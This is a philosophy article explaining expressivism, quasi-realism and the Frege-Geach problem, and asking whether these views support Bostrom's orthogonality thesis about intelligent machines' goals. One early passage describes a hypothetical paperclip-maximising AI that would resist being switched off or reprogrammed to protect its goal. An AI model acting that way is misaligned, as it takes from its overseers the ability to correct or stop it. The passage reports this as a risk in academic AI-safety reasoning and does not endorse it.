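# Expressivism, Quasi-Realism and the Orthogonality Thesis

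## What problem about moral judgment and motivation does expressivism address?

Expressivism is a theory about what people do when they make moral judgments. It belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of morality rather than which acts are right. Expressivists explain the meaning of a moral sentence by the attitude, accepted norm or plan that a speaker expresses with it, and not by a moral fact that the sentence represents. They deny that "Stealing is wrong" describes stealing in the way that "Stealing is common" does, although the two sentences look alike. The best-known versions come from the philosophers Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard.

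Much of expressivism's appeal comes from a puzzle about motivation. People who judge that they ought to do something usually feel some motivation to do it, and it is hard to see how a belief about the facts could motivate them by itself. The puzzle has become important in a newer debate about whether a very intelligent machine would have to share human moral goals.

### The orthogonality thesis

The central claim in that debate is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named and argued for in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in principle have "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. The name comes from the geometrical term for lines at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, nearly every point would represent a possible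 agent.

The "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and strongly wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong thinks the thesis is false if taken literally. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can have almost any final goal that is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Both versions concern what is possible. Bostrom adds that giving a superintelligent system any particular goal, including a humane one, might still be very hard in practice.

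In the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". His example is a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays. Anyone who counts good values as part of intelligence will reject the thesis, but they are using the word in a different sense from Bostrom.

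The usual illustration of the danger is the paperclip maximiser, an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom mentions it in passing, beside machines that count the grains of sand on an island or calculate the digits of pi for ever, and he thinks it would be easier to build a system with goals like these than one with human values. He also claims that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones, which is why even a goal that sounds harmless could be dangerous. Almost any agent can do more for its goal if it continues to exist and nobody alters the goal. A capable paperclip maximiser would therefore have reason to resist being switched off or reprogrammed, even without any ill will towards the people attempting it, and greater intelligence would make it better at resisting.

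If intelligence brought moral goals with it, this particular worry would fade as systems grew more capable. Armstrong reports that the argument that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally is "a surprisingly common one", even though philosophers who deny moral facts may find the orthogonality thesis too obvious to need defending. He observes that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to refuse to fire because people will die, and asks whether a far more intelligent bomb would be any different. He concludes only that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so designers will have to work at putting them in.

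### Beliefs, desires and the direction of fit

Whether a more intelligent bomb would be different depends partly on what beliefs can do and how they differ from desires. Philosophers often explain the difference by "direction of fit": a belief is meant to fit the world, whereas a desire is meant to get the world to fit it. Suppose Maria believes there is milk in the fridge, and there is none. Her belief is mistaken, and she ought to change it. If she instead wants there to be milk in the fridge, the lack of milk doesn't make her desire mistaken. If she changes anything, it will be the contents of the fridge.

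Elizabeth Anscombe gave the classic illustration in her book *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they serve different purposes. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, he has bought the wrong thing, and he can't fix that by changing the list. If the detective then writes down "butter", his record is wrong, and he should correct it.

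This picture suggests that action requires both a belief and a desire. Two people may both believe that the fridge is empty, yet only one goes to the shop, and the difference seems to lie in what each of them wants. This general view comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume and is now called Humean psychology. It holds that beliefs alone cannot motivate, and that no belief necessitates a desire distinct from it. The distinction between directions of fit supports this view but does not prove it. Some philosophers think that a single mental state could have both directions, and call such a state a "besire".

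### Three claims that cannot all be true

Hume used his psychology to argue against the moral rationalists of his day, who thought that reason alone discovers the difference between right and wrong. Morals, he wrote, "excite passions, and produce or prevent actions". In his view, reason by itself can do neither, so the rules of morality cannot be conclusions of reason. Eggers (2015), in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, writes that the modern version of this argument is widely regarded as the most powerful one for denying that moral judgments are beliefs, although scholars dispute whether Hume himself denied this.

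The modern argument starts from three claims, each of which has a good deal going for it.

Cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are beliefs that represent how things are. Moral judgments appear to be beliefs because people argue over moral questions, call each other's answers true or false, and worry that their own answers may be wrong.

Motivational internalism is the view that making a moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. If a man says that eating meat is wrong but orders steak every night without any reluctance, his friends will start to doubt that he meant it.

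Humean psychology completes the set. The conflict comes out when all three apply to one person:

1. Suppose Maria judges that she ought to give money to famine relief.
2. By cognitivism, her judgment is a belief.
3. By motivational internalism, anyone who makes this judgment must have some motivation to give.
4. By Humean psychology, a belief alone cannot supply that motivation, so it must involve a desire distinct from the belief.
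5. Also by Humean psychology, no belief necessitates a distinct desire, so a person could have Maria's belief and lack the desire.
6. Such a person would make the judgment with no motivation to give, which contradicts step 3.

Any two of the claims are consistent, so rejecting one is enough to resolve the conflict. Expressivists reject cognitivism and hold that a moral judgment is more like a desire or a plan than a belief about the facts. Externalists reject motivational internalism and hold that moral judgments motivate only people who also care about doing what is right. Anti-Humeans reject Humean psychology and hold that a moral belief can motivate a person on its own or can bring the necessary desire with it.

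The argument for the expressivist solution is less secure than its numbered steps make it look. Eggers points out that if besires (states that are both beliefs and desires) are possible, the argument can show at most that moral judgments are not *just* beliefs. He also points out that Humean psychology could be either a description of how minds happen to work or a claim about what any belief could do. Expressivism is normally a theory of what moral language and moral judgment are, and a description of how minds happen to work cannot support such a theory. The same ambiguity matters for the orthogonality thesis because the thesis covers every possible agent. A discovery that human beliefs never motivate on their own would not show what an artificial mind's beliefs could do.

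Critics of motivational internalism describe people in deep depression who sincerely judge that they ought to help a friend but feel no motivation to do it. Many defenders respond by limiting the claim to people who meet certain conditions, such as being rational or psychologically healthy. Eggers thinks the motivational argument for expressivism needs only the weaker claim that moral judgments are potentially motivating, which many opponents of expressivism already accept. If he is right, cases of depression do not seriously threaten expressivism.

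### From moral knowledge to goals

The choice between these solutions bears on what an intelligent machine could want. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, sets out what he calls the motivating belief objection to the orthogonality thesis. According to the objection, an agent gains true beliefs as its intelligence grows, and some true beliefs motivate whoever holds them. If moral realism is correct, so that there are moral facts to discover, and if beliefs about those facts are among the motivating ones, then a sufficiently intelligent agent would learn what is right and be moved to do it. On a strong enough version of the objection, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not exist, because in becoming superintelligent it would have learned what is right and been moved to do that instead.

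Bostrom notes that Humean psychology blocks this argument, because on that view no belief motivates by itself. An externalist who accepts Humean psychology can also block it by saying that the machine might learn every moral truth and not care. An expressivist rejects an earlier assumption, that moral judgments are factual knowledge which an intelligent system would acquire along with the rest. So only an anti-Humean can supply the motivating beliefs the argument needs, and they must also show that there are moral facts and that intelligence alone would find them.

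Bostrom does not want his thesis to depend on Hume, and he offers three ways it could be true even if Humean psychology were false. First, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do. A machine might be motivated by a moral belief and still make paperclips. Second, an agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Third, it might be possible to build a powerful system in which nothing works like a human belief or desire, so a theory about how beliefs affect desires would not apply to it.

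These replies vary in strength. Danaher expects a committed moral realist to dismiss the appeal to overriding desires, because moral beliefs are the ones most likely to prevail over desires. He has trouble imagining a mind with nothing like beliefs or desires, though he allows that it may be possible. He finds it harder to answer the suggestion that an intelligent agent might lack the motivating beliefs. Designers would presumably want their systems to form true beliefs, but Bostrom only has to claim that skill in planning does not guarantee true beliefs about morality. Bostrom also suggests that an agent brilliant at prediction and planning might come across a moral fact without fully grasping it, because doing so may take a separate faculty. Danaher has some sympathy for a version of the motivating belief objection, but he recommends proceeding as if the orthogonality thesis were true,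 because the philosophy is uncertain and the possible harm is very large.

### How many philosophers hold these views

In 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed academic philosophers on a hundred questions, and 1,785 completed the survey. The questions covered several topics related to the orthogonality thesis, but not the thesis itself. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give the following shares of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each view. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and the figures exclude those who skipped a question or did not know the issue well enough to answer.

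| Question | Answers | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgment | Cognitivism 69%, non-cognitivism 21% | 1,636 |
| Moral motivation | Internalism 41%, externalism 39% | 1,429 |
| Metaethics | Moral realism 62%, moral anti-realism 26% | 1,719 |
| Nature of morality | Naturalist realism 32%, non-naturalism 27%, constructivism 21%, expressivism 11%, error theory 5% | 1,024 |
| Practical reason | Aristotelian 39%, Humean 31%, Kantian 19% | 888 |

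Most philosophers think that moral judgments are beliefs, so expressivism is a minority position. On motivation they are split almost evenly, and many are unsure. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* page records 12% as undecided and another 6% as finding the question too unclear to answer. The survey did not ask directly about Humean psychology. The closest question was about practical reason, but Humeanism about practical reason is usually a claim about what people have reason to do rather than what can motivate them.

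Multiplying these percentages together would not reliably estimate how many philosophers hold a given combination of views, because the answers are correlated. Philosophers who accept cognitivism tend strongly to accept moral realism as well (the correlation is 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match). Views on motivation correlate much more weakly with answers to the other main questions, at no more than 0.22, so knowing that someone is an internalist does little to help predict their other philosophical views.

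It is hard to infer from such answers whether philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis. An online post, *How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis?*, estimated support at 66% using survey responses that predate Bostrom's paper. It counted as a supporter everyone who did not combine moral realism, cognitivism and internalism. Commenters pointed out that a philosopher could hold all three views and still accept the thesis, for instance by taking internalism to apply only to human beings. Others could reject the thesis for reasons unrelated to morality. The post's author conceded that the true figure might be anywhere from 50% to 80%, though that range is also a guess.

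Expressivism seems to support the orthogonality thesis, because it implies that a system would not acquire moral judgments simply by learning more facts. But Blackburn, Gibbard and others also defend quasi-realism, the project of showing that an expressivist is entitled to speak of moral truth, knowledge and error. That raises two questions. Does expressivism alone imply that any intelligent agent could have any final goal, or does that conclusion need a further premise about psychology? And if there is moral truth to be known in the quasi-realist's sense, can a critic of the thesis again argue that a system that knows enough must want the right things?

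## What is a moral judgment, according to Blackburn and Gibbard?

Blackburn and Gibbard built their theories on emotivism, the view that people use moral sentences to express feelings rather than to state facts. A. J. Ayer made it famous in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He thought that a sentence states something only if it is true by definition or can be tested by observation, and that "Lying is wrong" is neither. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*, he compared that sentence to "Lying!!", with the exclamation marks showing a special kind of disapproval. Charles Stevenson reached a similar view by looking at how people use moral words. He thought they use them more to influence each other than to inform, and that such words have an "emotive meaning", a tendency to arouse feelings or to result from them. Neither philosopher thought that a speaker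 *reports* a feeling. If "Torture is wrong" meant "I disapprove of torture", two people who gave opposite verdicts could both be telling the truth about themselves, so they wouldn't be disagreeing. Emotivists think the speaker is more like someone booing, who shows dislike without saying that they feel it.

The view that moral judgments merely express disapproval does not explain what makes them moral, since people also boo football teams and dislike spinach. It also does not explain how people reason with moral sentences, since they do not reason with boos.

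### Blackburn: from beliefs to attitudes

In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn treats a person's moral sensibility as a function that takes beliefs about the world as input and gives attitudes as output. Suppose Maria discovers that a shopkeeper has been charging confused elderly customers twice. Given her sensibility, this belief leads her to despise him and stop shopping there. Her brother may believe the same thing and not care. On Blackburn's view, he need not have missed any fact about the shopkeeper. He and Maria differ in how they get from belief to attitude, and Maria may also have an attitude toward that difference, such as deploring her brother's indifference.

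A moral realist would add a step, in which Maria notices that the overcharging is wrong and despises the shopkeeper for that reason. In *An Ethical Dialogue*, Blackburn imagines a conversation between a realist, an expressivist and a quasi-realist, in which the quasi-realist calls this extra step a fifth wheel. People who learn of an atrocity go straight from what happened to horror, and the atrocity itself horrifies them, not some further property it has. The realist thinks horror is proper only once we are satisfied that the deed was wrong. The quasi-realist answers that people need to share the horror because that is our best defence against future atrocities, but that it is hard to see why they should care about a moral property that stands apart from human concerns. A realist could fairly reply that a useful reaction may still be incorrect, so Blackburn also needs an account of moral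 truth.

Most attitudes are not moral ones. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn describes a staircase that leads up from simple likes and dislikes. Suppose Maria's neighbour beats his dog. At the bottom of the staircase, she merely prefers not to see it, as she might prefer not to smell his cigars. A step up, the beating makes her angry. Higher still, she welcomes and encourages the same anger in others, and she now treats the beating as something like a moral issue. Near the top, she regards the anger as compulsory and turns against people who don't feel it. She may even turn against people who are angry themselves but tolerate those who aren't.

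On this account, a moral attitude need not involve a special feeling. It can be ordinary anger or admiration that a person also demands of others. The quasi-realist in Blackburn's dialogue explains the word "really" in the same way. Someone who says that the people behind the Holocaust were really evil is signalling that revulsion at them is not up for debate, and that all decent people "must share" it.

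Critics have objected that this does not separate values from cravings. An addict may badly want a drug, but wanting it is not the same as judging it to be good. The staircase partly answers the objection, because many addicts hate their craving and would be appalled to see it in their children. But another addict might be content with his craving and urge everyone he meets to acquire it. Blackburn could say that this man really does value the drug. That is not absurd, but it makes the difference between valuing something and being very keen on it a matter of degree.

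### Gibbard: norms for actions and feelings

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard instead starts by explaining what people are doing when they call something "rational", and then uses that account to explain "wrong". To a first approximation, to call an action rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. A norm here is a rule that sorts actions, described in non-moral terms, into forbidden, permitted and required. Accepting a norm is a state of mind that tends to guide what a person does and feels, and that disposes them to avow the norm in discussion with others.

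"Rational" is therefore a normative word for Gibbard, just as "wrong" is. Parfit thought that his imaginary man who is indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays was irrational. Another philosopher might agree with Parfit about everything the man believes, wants and does, and still think his indifference makes sense. On Gibbard's account, the two philosophers accept different norms. No test of the man's planning ability could settle their disagreement, because they may agree that he plans superbly. Rationality in Gibbard's sense therefore differs from intelligence in Bostrom's sense, which is a skill that an observer can measure without taking a view on what it makes sense to want.

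On this theory, moral judgments are judgments about when guilt and anger are rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* sets out the definition in two stages. A person is blameworthy for an action if it would be rational for them to feel guilty about it and for others to resent them for it. An action is wrong if it breaks standards that a person in a normal state of mind would ordinarily be blameworthy for breaking, whether deliberately or through negligence. Specifying a normal state of mind allows for excuses. A driver who has been secretly drugged may act wrongly even though it makes no sense to blame her. The definition also separates wrongdoing from foolishness, since going out in the rain without a coat is silly but gives nobody cause for resentment.

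Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, gives an everyday example of how such judgments work. He feels a flash of resentment when someone takes the piece of cake he wanted. Then he reflects that the other person had as much right to it as he did, and the resentment may subside. If it doesn't, and he complains, the others present may correct him. Gibbard speculates that humans evolved to govern their emotions through language in this way. Resentment brings an urge to punish, and someone who keeps acting on resentments that nobody else thinks justified may end up worse off in the long run.

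Gibbard and Blackburn agree that moral thought involves reactions to people's reactions, but disagree about whether it requires a distinct psychological mechanism. Gibbard doubts that the ordinary interplay of attitudes can explain how norms come to govern us. Blackburn replies in *Assessing Feelings* (2022) that people worry about whether all sorts of their reactions are justified. He thinks the self-consciousness of a social animal explains this worry without any special capacity for normative governance.

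### Gibbard: judgments as plans

By *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard had replaced norm acceptance with planning. He now held that deciding what one ought to do amounts to deciding what to do. If Maria concludes that she ought to see a dentist, she has thereby decided to go, rather than discovered a fact and then had to decide whether to go.

This seems to leave out judgments about other people, since Maria cannot decide what Caesar will do. Gibbard answers that people make plans for situations they will never be in. To judge that Caesar ought not to have crossed the Rubicon is to plan not to cross it if in exactly Caesar's circumstances. Such plans are strange, but Gibbard thinks they are useful because people prepare for their own choices by thinking through other people's.

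A person can also decide on an option without judging that they ought to choose it. Buridan's ass starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. A sensible ass would pick one, say the left-hand pile, without having to think that it ought to eat from that pile. Gibbard therefore ties normative judgment to the stage at which a person forms preferences, before any arbitrary picking. To think an option okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. An agent ought to do something if it is okay to do it and not okay not to.

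Gibbard extends the idea to feelings, although he admits that talk of planning them sounds artificial, since nobody can choose to stop resenting the person who ate the cake. But the judgment that resentment is unwarranted works much like a plan not to resent, because feelings respond to such judgments to some extent. To think an act wrong is then, roughly, to plan for others to resent it and for whoever does it to feel guilty. At the philosopher Howard Nye's suggestion, Gibbard adds the guilt-tinged aversion one feels when considering the act beforehand.

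Many philosophers would object that a plan for how to live just *is* a belief about how one ought to live, so planning cannot explain what "ought" means. Gibbard replies that they still have to say what the belief is about. If their answer involves properties outside the natural world, he would rather begin with decisions, which he thinks everyone understands.

A more specific objection relies on the requirement that a person's plans be consistent. Shea, in *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack*, describes Claire, whose uncle is in hospital. She could drive there to visit him, which would be best, or stay at home and telephone him, but not both. Whenever she sets out for the hospital, she ends up having a massage at the spa next door. It seems coherent to think that Claire should visit and also that, since she won't, she should stay at home and call. Yet nobody can coherently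 plan to do both, so if the two judgments are plans, they conflict. Some moral philosophers think that only the judgment in favour of visiting is correct, while others accept both. Shea objects that a theory of what "ought" means should not imply that one side of a live moral dispute is incoherent. Gibbard might treat the judgment about calling as conditional on Claire's failure to visit. Shea rejects that reply in a similar case, arguing that once we know the person will fail, we also draw the unconditional conclusion. The objection does not undermine the link between judging and planning in ordinary cases, but it does suggest that we can coherently combine "ought" judgments in ways that we cannot combine plans.

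### Why "if" causes trouble

The most influential objection to theories of this kind comes from Peter Geach, who published it in 1965 and credited the underlying point to the logician Gottlob Frege. A standard version of what philosophers now call the Frege-Geach problem uses this argument:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

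The argument is plainly valid, so anyone who accepts the premises is committed to the conclusion. According to Ayer, a speaker who asserts the first premise expresses disapproval of lying. But a person can assert the second premise without disapproving of lying, just as one can say "If it is snowing, the children will want to play outside" on a warm day. So "lying is wrong" does not express disapproval when it follows "if". If its meaning in the first premise consists in the disapproval it expresses there, it must mean something else in the second. The argument would then be invalid for the same reason as "This river has a bank, and if a place has a bank you can open an account there, so you can open an account at this river", which uses "bank" in two senses.

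Anyone who thinks that moral sentences represent facts can easily explain how "Lying is wrong" keeps its meaning when a speaker asserts it in one premise and merely supposes it in the other, because it describes the same purported fact in both. Emotivists seem to have nothing that could take the place of that fact. In *Quasi-Realism in Moral Philosophy*, an interview with Dall'Agnol (2002), Blackburn illustrates the difficulty with kindness to one's mother. A speaker can cheer for it, but "if hurray to be kind to your mother" is not English. He recalls that the problem persuaded many philosophers that emotivism could not work, and that he set out to answer it because he thought the emotivists were fundamentally right.

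Grammar is the smallest part of the problem. In *Higher-Order Attitudes, Frege's Abyss, and the Truth in Propositions*, Schroeder (2011) sets two requirements for a solution. It should explain what it is to think "if P, then Q", given only what it is to think P and what it is to think Q. It should also explain why someone who accepts P and "if P, then Q" but not Q is under rational pressure to change their mind about something.

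### Blackburn's answer: attitudes to attitudes

Blackburn's proposal in *Spreading the Word* uses the idea that people approve and disapprove of one another's sensibilities. To accept a conditional is to take an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. Someone who thinks that if lying is wrong then so is getting your brother to lie endorses a sensibility in which disapproval of the one goes with disapproval of the other. Schroeder finds the idea clearer in negative form. Writing [P] for the state of mind of thinking P, and BOO for disapproval, he gives the rule as:

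[if P, then Q] = BOO([P] and not [Q])

Suppose Tom accepts both premises of the argument about lying but not its conclusion. By accepting the first premise, he disapproves of lying. By accepting the second, he disapproves of the state of disapproving of lying but not of getting a little brother to lie. He is in that state himself, so he disapproves of his own state of mind. He can escape by coming to disapprove of getting his brother to lie, by ceasing to disapprove of lying, or by giving up the conditional. A valid argument ought to present this choice, and the rule works for any P and Q. In *An Ethical Dialogue*, the quasi-realist says that a politician who thinks he must not lie but may break his promises has a "fracture" in his attitudes. The quasi-realist treats "if" as a device for looking for such fractures.

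Early critics thought that Blackburn had identified the wrong kind of fault. Tom has apparently done something he disapproves of, which is more like hypocrisy than a logical mistake. Mark van Roojen raised a more damaging difficulty in 1996. If thinking something wrong is just disapproving of it, then according to the rule "if P, then Q" expresses the same state of mind as "it is wrong to think P without thinking Q". Yet the two sentences behave differently in arguments. Suppose Maria thinks it is wrong to disapprove of lying without disapproving of gossip, because the people in her village are so self-righteous about lying and so relaxed about gossip. She also thinks that lying is wrong. It does not follow logically that gossip is wrong, because she was objecting to the villagers' lopsided attitudes. But according to the rule it would follow, just as if she had said "If lying is wrong, then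 gossip is wrong."

Having "if" express a different attitude from the one "wrong" expresses is not enough, because the same problem would arise for any predicate that could express the new attitude. Schroeder long believed that this defeated Blackburn's approach, but later thought that a modified version might work. Blackburn himself moved towards saying that someone who accepts the conditional about lying is committed either to giving up the attitude in its "if" clause or to taking on the one in its main clause. That is a better description of what logic requires, though a critic will ask where the commitment comes from.

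### Gibbard's answer: worlds and hyperplans

Gibbard explains a judgment by what it excludes. An ordinary belief excludes ways the world might be. If Maria believes that there is milk in the fridge, she excludes every possibility in which there isn't. A plan likewise excludes ways of acting. To treat the two together, Gibbard pairs a complete way the world might be with a hyperplan, which settles what to do in every possible situation. A hyperplan only has to be consistent, so it can be as peculiar or vile as you like. No human being has one. Each pair represents one way of making up one's mind about everything, and the content of a judgment is the set of pairs it does not exclude.

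For example, suppose Maria is looking at a button. In world w1, pressing it kills someone, and in world w2, pressing it is harmless. Hyperplan h1 rules out pressing the button only where doing so kills someone, and hyperplan h2 never rules it out. Pairing each world with each hyperplan gives four combinations.

| Pair | "Pressing kills" | "If pressing kills, it is ruled out" | "Pressing is ruled out" |
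|---|---|---|---|
| w1, h1 | open | open | open |
| w1, h2 | open | excluded | excluded |
| w2, h1 | excluded | open | excluded |
| w2, h2 | excluded | open | excluded |

"Pressing kills" is purely factual, so it is neutral between the plans and leaves both (w1, h1) and (w1, h2). The conditional excludes a pair only if pressing kills in that world and the hyperplan allows pressing, which is true of (w1, h2) alone. Someone who accepts both judgments has only (w1, h1) left, where pressing is ruled out. The argument is valid because the premises already exclude every pair that the conclusion excludes.

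Someone who accepts the conditional but doesn't know whether pressing kills has not ruled out pressing. She still has three pairs open, and h1 rules out pressing in only one of them. So "it is ruled out" makes its usual contribution to the sentence without expressing a decision against pressing. Geach thought a theory like this could not explain how that is possible.

The same procedure works when the "if" clause is itself about what to do. "If lying is ruled out, then getting your little brother to lie is ruled out" excludes every pair whose hyperplan forbids lying but allows getting him to lie. "Lying is ruled out" excludes every pair whose hyperplan allows lying. In every remaining pair, the hyperplan forbids getting him to lie. The method can handle judgments that mix factual and practical parts in any combination, without a separate rule for each kind of sentence.

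Adam Morton doubts that Gibbard can rely on these imaginary complete minds as much as he does. In *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, Morton examines Gibbard's claim that people are committed to whatever they would accept in every complete state they could reach without changing their minds. Morton has no opinion about who the next prime minister of Canada will be, and he knows it. If he only added opinions until he had one on everything, he would believe that a woman will be the next prime minister while still believing that he had no view on the matter, and no sane agent thinks like that. If Gibbard excludes such states, every remaining one includes the belief that one's opinions are complete, so the principle absurdly implies that Morton should now believe that his own opinions are complete.

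His main target is Gibbard's use of the principle to prove general claims about normative language, such as the claim that there must be some factual property that all and only the okay actions share. The button argument requires much less, because its pairs only keep track of which combinations of fact and plan a judgment excludes. It doesn't matter for this purpose whether anyone could live with a completed mind.

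### The trouble with "not"

A harder problem lies in a very short word. Nicholas Unwin pointed it out in 1999, and Schroeder developed it at length in *Being For* (2008). Start with "Maria thinks that pressing is wrong". There are three places to put a "not":

- Maria does *not* think that pressing is wrong.
- Maria thinks that pressing is *not* wrong.
- Maria thinks that *not* pressing is wrong.

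These mean different things. Maria may have no opinion, think pressing is permissible, or think it compulsory. Suppose that thinking something wrong is simply disapproving of it. A "not" can go in only two places in "Maria disapproves of pressing": she does not disapprove of pressing, or she disapproves of not pressing. Neither means that she thinks pressing is *not* wrong.

The obvious remedy is to say that in this case she has a further attitude towards pressing, called tolerance. An expressivist then has to explain why tolerating something is inconsistent with disapproving of it. Believing that it is raining is inconsistent with believing that it is not because the same attitude is held towards two contradictory things, but disapproval and tolerance are different attitudes towards the same thing. They obviously conflict, but that is because we already understand tolerance as thinking something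 not wrong, which is what the expressivist was trying to explain.

Gibbard's pairs do not remove the difficulty. The set for "Pressing is not ruled out" is easy to write down, since it contains every pair that "Pressing is ruled out" excludes. But the theory is supposed to explain meaning by states of mind, so Gibbard must also describe the state of a person who has excluded all the hyperplans that rule out pressing. Her state must differ from that of someone undecided, who hasn't excluded anything.

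Gibbard replies that someone who thinks pressing is okay *disagrees* with ruling it out, while the undecided person doesn't. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, he says that to think an act okay is to rule out preferring any alternative. Planning not to press and disagreeing with any such plan are then inconsistent by their nature, much as accepting a claim and rejecting it are. He doesn't try to reduce disagreement to anything more basic. That isn't obviously illegitimate, because a theory that explains logic by facts and propositions also assumes that one cannot coherently accept and reject the same proposition.

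Schroeder thinks the comparison makes expressivism look stronger than it is. There are uncontroversial examples of a single attitude that becomes inconsistent when its objects contradict each other. Intention is one, since it makes no sense to intend both to go and not to go. He sees no equally clear examples of two distinct attitudes that are inconsistent just because they have the same object. The dispute is therefore about what a theory may assume at the start. Gibbard's reply seems adequate if we understand disagreement with a plan independently of moral words, and people do seem able to disagree about what to do before they have agreed on a theory of "ought". But the reply only points to the clash between attitudes, so it won't satisfy an opponent who wants that clash explained.

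### How tightly judgment binds motive

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Expressivism* (2015) says that what people do is good evidence of the morality they accept. Expressivists are supposed to be able to explain this because they think moral opinions are a kind of practical attitude. But good evidence can mislead, and Blackburn and Gibbard disagree about how far a person's motives can differ from their moral judgments.

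R. M. Hare, whose theory treats moral judgments as something like commands, held an extreme view of how moral judgment relates to action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, he thought that nobody can do one thing while judging "genuinely and in the fullest sense" that they ought to do another. If he was right, weakness of will, which most people believe they have experienced, would always involve some insincerity or inability.

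Gibbard's 1990 theory is more relaxed. He separates accepting a norm from being in its grip, and uses Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s to show the difference. Milgram's assistant told volunteers to give a stranger what they took to be painful electric shocks, and many carried on to the end in obvious distress. In Gibbard's view, these people accepted that the norm against hurting someone mattered more than the norm of cooperating with an experimenter, but they were still in the grip of the norm of cooperation. They would have endorsed the norm against hurting someone in a calm discussion, and they felt its force enough to sweat, but it did not control what they did.

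Gibbard's 2003 theory again ties moral judgment more closely to action. If judging that one ought to do something now is deciding to do it now, it is hard to see how a person could make the judgment and not act. Gibbard considers a man who thinks he ought to defy a bully and could do so, but doesn't. If every part of the man's mind had accepted that he ought to, Gibbard says, he would have done it, so some part of him had not accepted it. This is close to Hare's view, though it allows that the man's judgment was sincere as far as it went. Some readers will think it misdescribes a person who sees with complete clarity that he should stop drinking and has another drink.

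All of that concerns what a person ought to do all things considered. Judging an act wrong is less closely tied to action, because it is planning to feel a certain way about the act. Gibbard leaves open whether planning to feel a guilty aversion to an act must always go with planning not to do it. A person can also plan to have a feeling and then not have it. A woman might be so listless with depression that she feels no inclination to help a friend, although she judges that neglecting him would be wrong. Gibbard can say that she regards guilt as warranted but that her illness keeps her from feeling it. If she insists that she ought, all things considered, to get up and help him this minute, and she could do it, it is harder on his later theory to accept that she believes what she says.

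Blackburn accepts such cases more readily. He concedes in *Ruling Passions* that externalists, who think people can make moral judgments without being moved by them, can point to real individuals who know what is good and are not moved by it. But he thinks these cases depend on the normal one. We can recognise the listless woman's thought as a moral judgment because she used to care, because she would be moved if she recovered, and because her words belong to a practice in which people generally are moved. His internalism is thus a claim about moral judgment in general, and it allows for many individual failures. Nor does he need to doubt that the man with the drink is sincere, since the man's attitude against it may be real but weaker than his thirst.

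Milton's Satan presents a different challenge, because he is neither weak nor listless. In *Paradise Lost* he says "Evil, be thou my good" and pursues it energetically. If calling something evil is being against it, he should be unintelligible. Satan has just been tormented by remorse, so reading "evil" as merely "what God forbids" would make him duller than the character Milton wrote. Blackburn's approach suits him better. Satan was an angel, knows from experience what it is to love the good, and is rebelling against an attitude he has not wholly lost. His defiance would make no sense in a creature that had never been moved by anything it called good. Gibbard's later theory allows for a Satan who thinks his actions warrant guilt and everyone's resentment and has decided to go ahead anyway, but not for one who concludes with his whole mind that destroying mankind is not the thing to do and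 then freely sets about it.

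## Does expressivism leave any goal open to any intelligent agent?

People who discuss the orthogonality thesis often say that it follows from non-cognitivism, the family of views that includes expressivism. They reason that if moral judgments express attitudes, intelligence could never uncover a moral fact that would change an agent's goals. On this view, a more intelligent paperclip maximiser would know more about the world but would still want to make paperclips.

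Written out in full, the argument goes something like this:

1. Moral judgments are attitudes, accepted norms or plans, and not beliefs that represent facts.
2. As an agent becomes more intelligent, it gets better at forming true beliefs and at finding means to its ends.
3. No true belief, and no skill at finding means, forces an agent to adopt a final goal or give one up.
4. So more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

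The argument depends almost entirely on step 3, which expressivism doesn't establish. Expressivists hold that a moral attitude is not a belief. It doesn't follow that no amount of belief could force the attitude on someone, because one kind of state can produce another.

An expressivist could think that nobody can fully understand what it is like to burn to death without coming to oppose burning people. She would still agree with Blackburn and Gibbard that this opposition is an attitude, and that "Burning people is wrong" expresses it. If the understanding always brings the attitude, some goals are closed to any agent that understands enough about pain. Her view may be implausible as a claim about every possible mind, but it doesn't contradict expressivism. Expressivism is only a theory about moral and other normative judgments, and what motivates the agent here is a non-moral belief about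 what burning feels like.

Humean psychology would fill the gap between expressivism and orthogonality, because it holds that no belief necessitates a distinct desire. Many expressivists already accept it, since it is a premise of the best-known argument for their view. This is probably why the step to orthogonality feels automatic to them. But someone who became an expressivist for another reason, such as being unable to find a place for moral facts in the natural world, still has to decide whether Hume was right about motivation.

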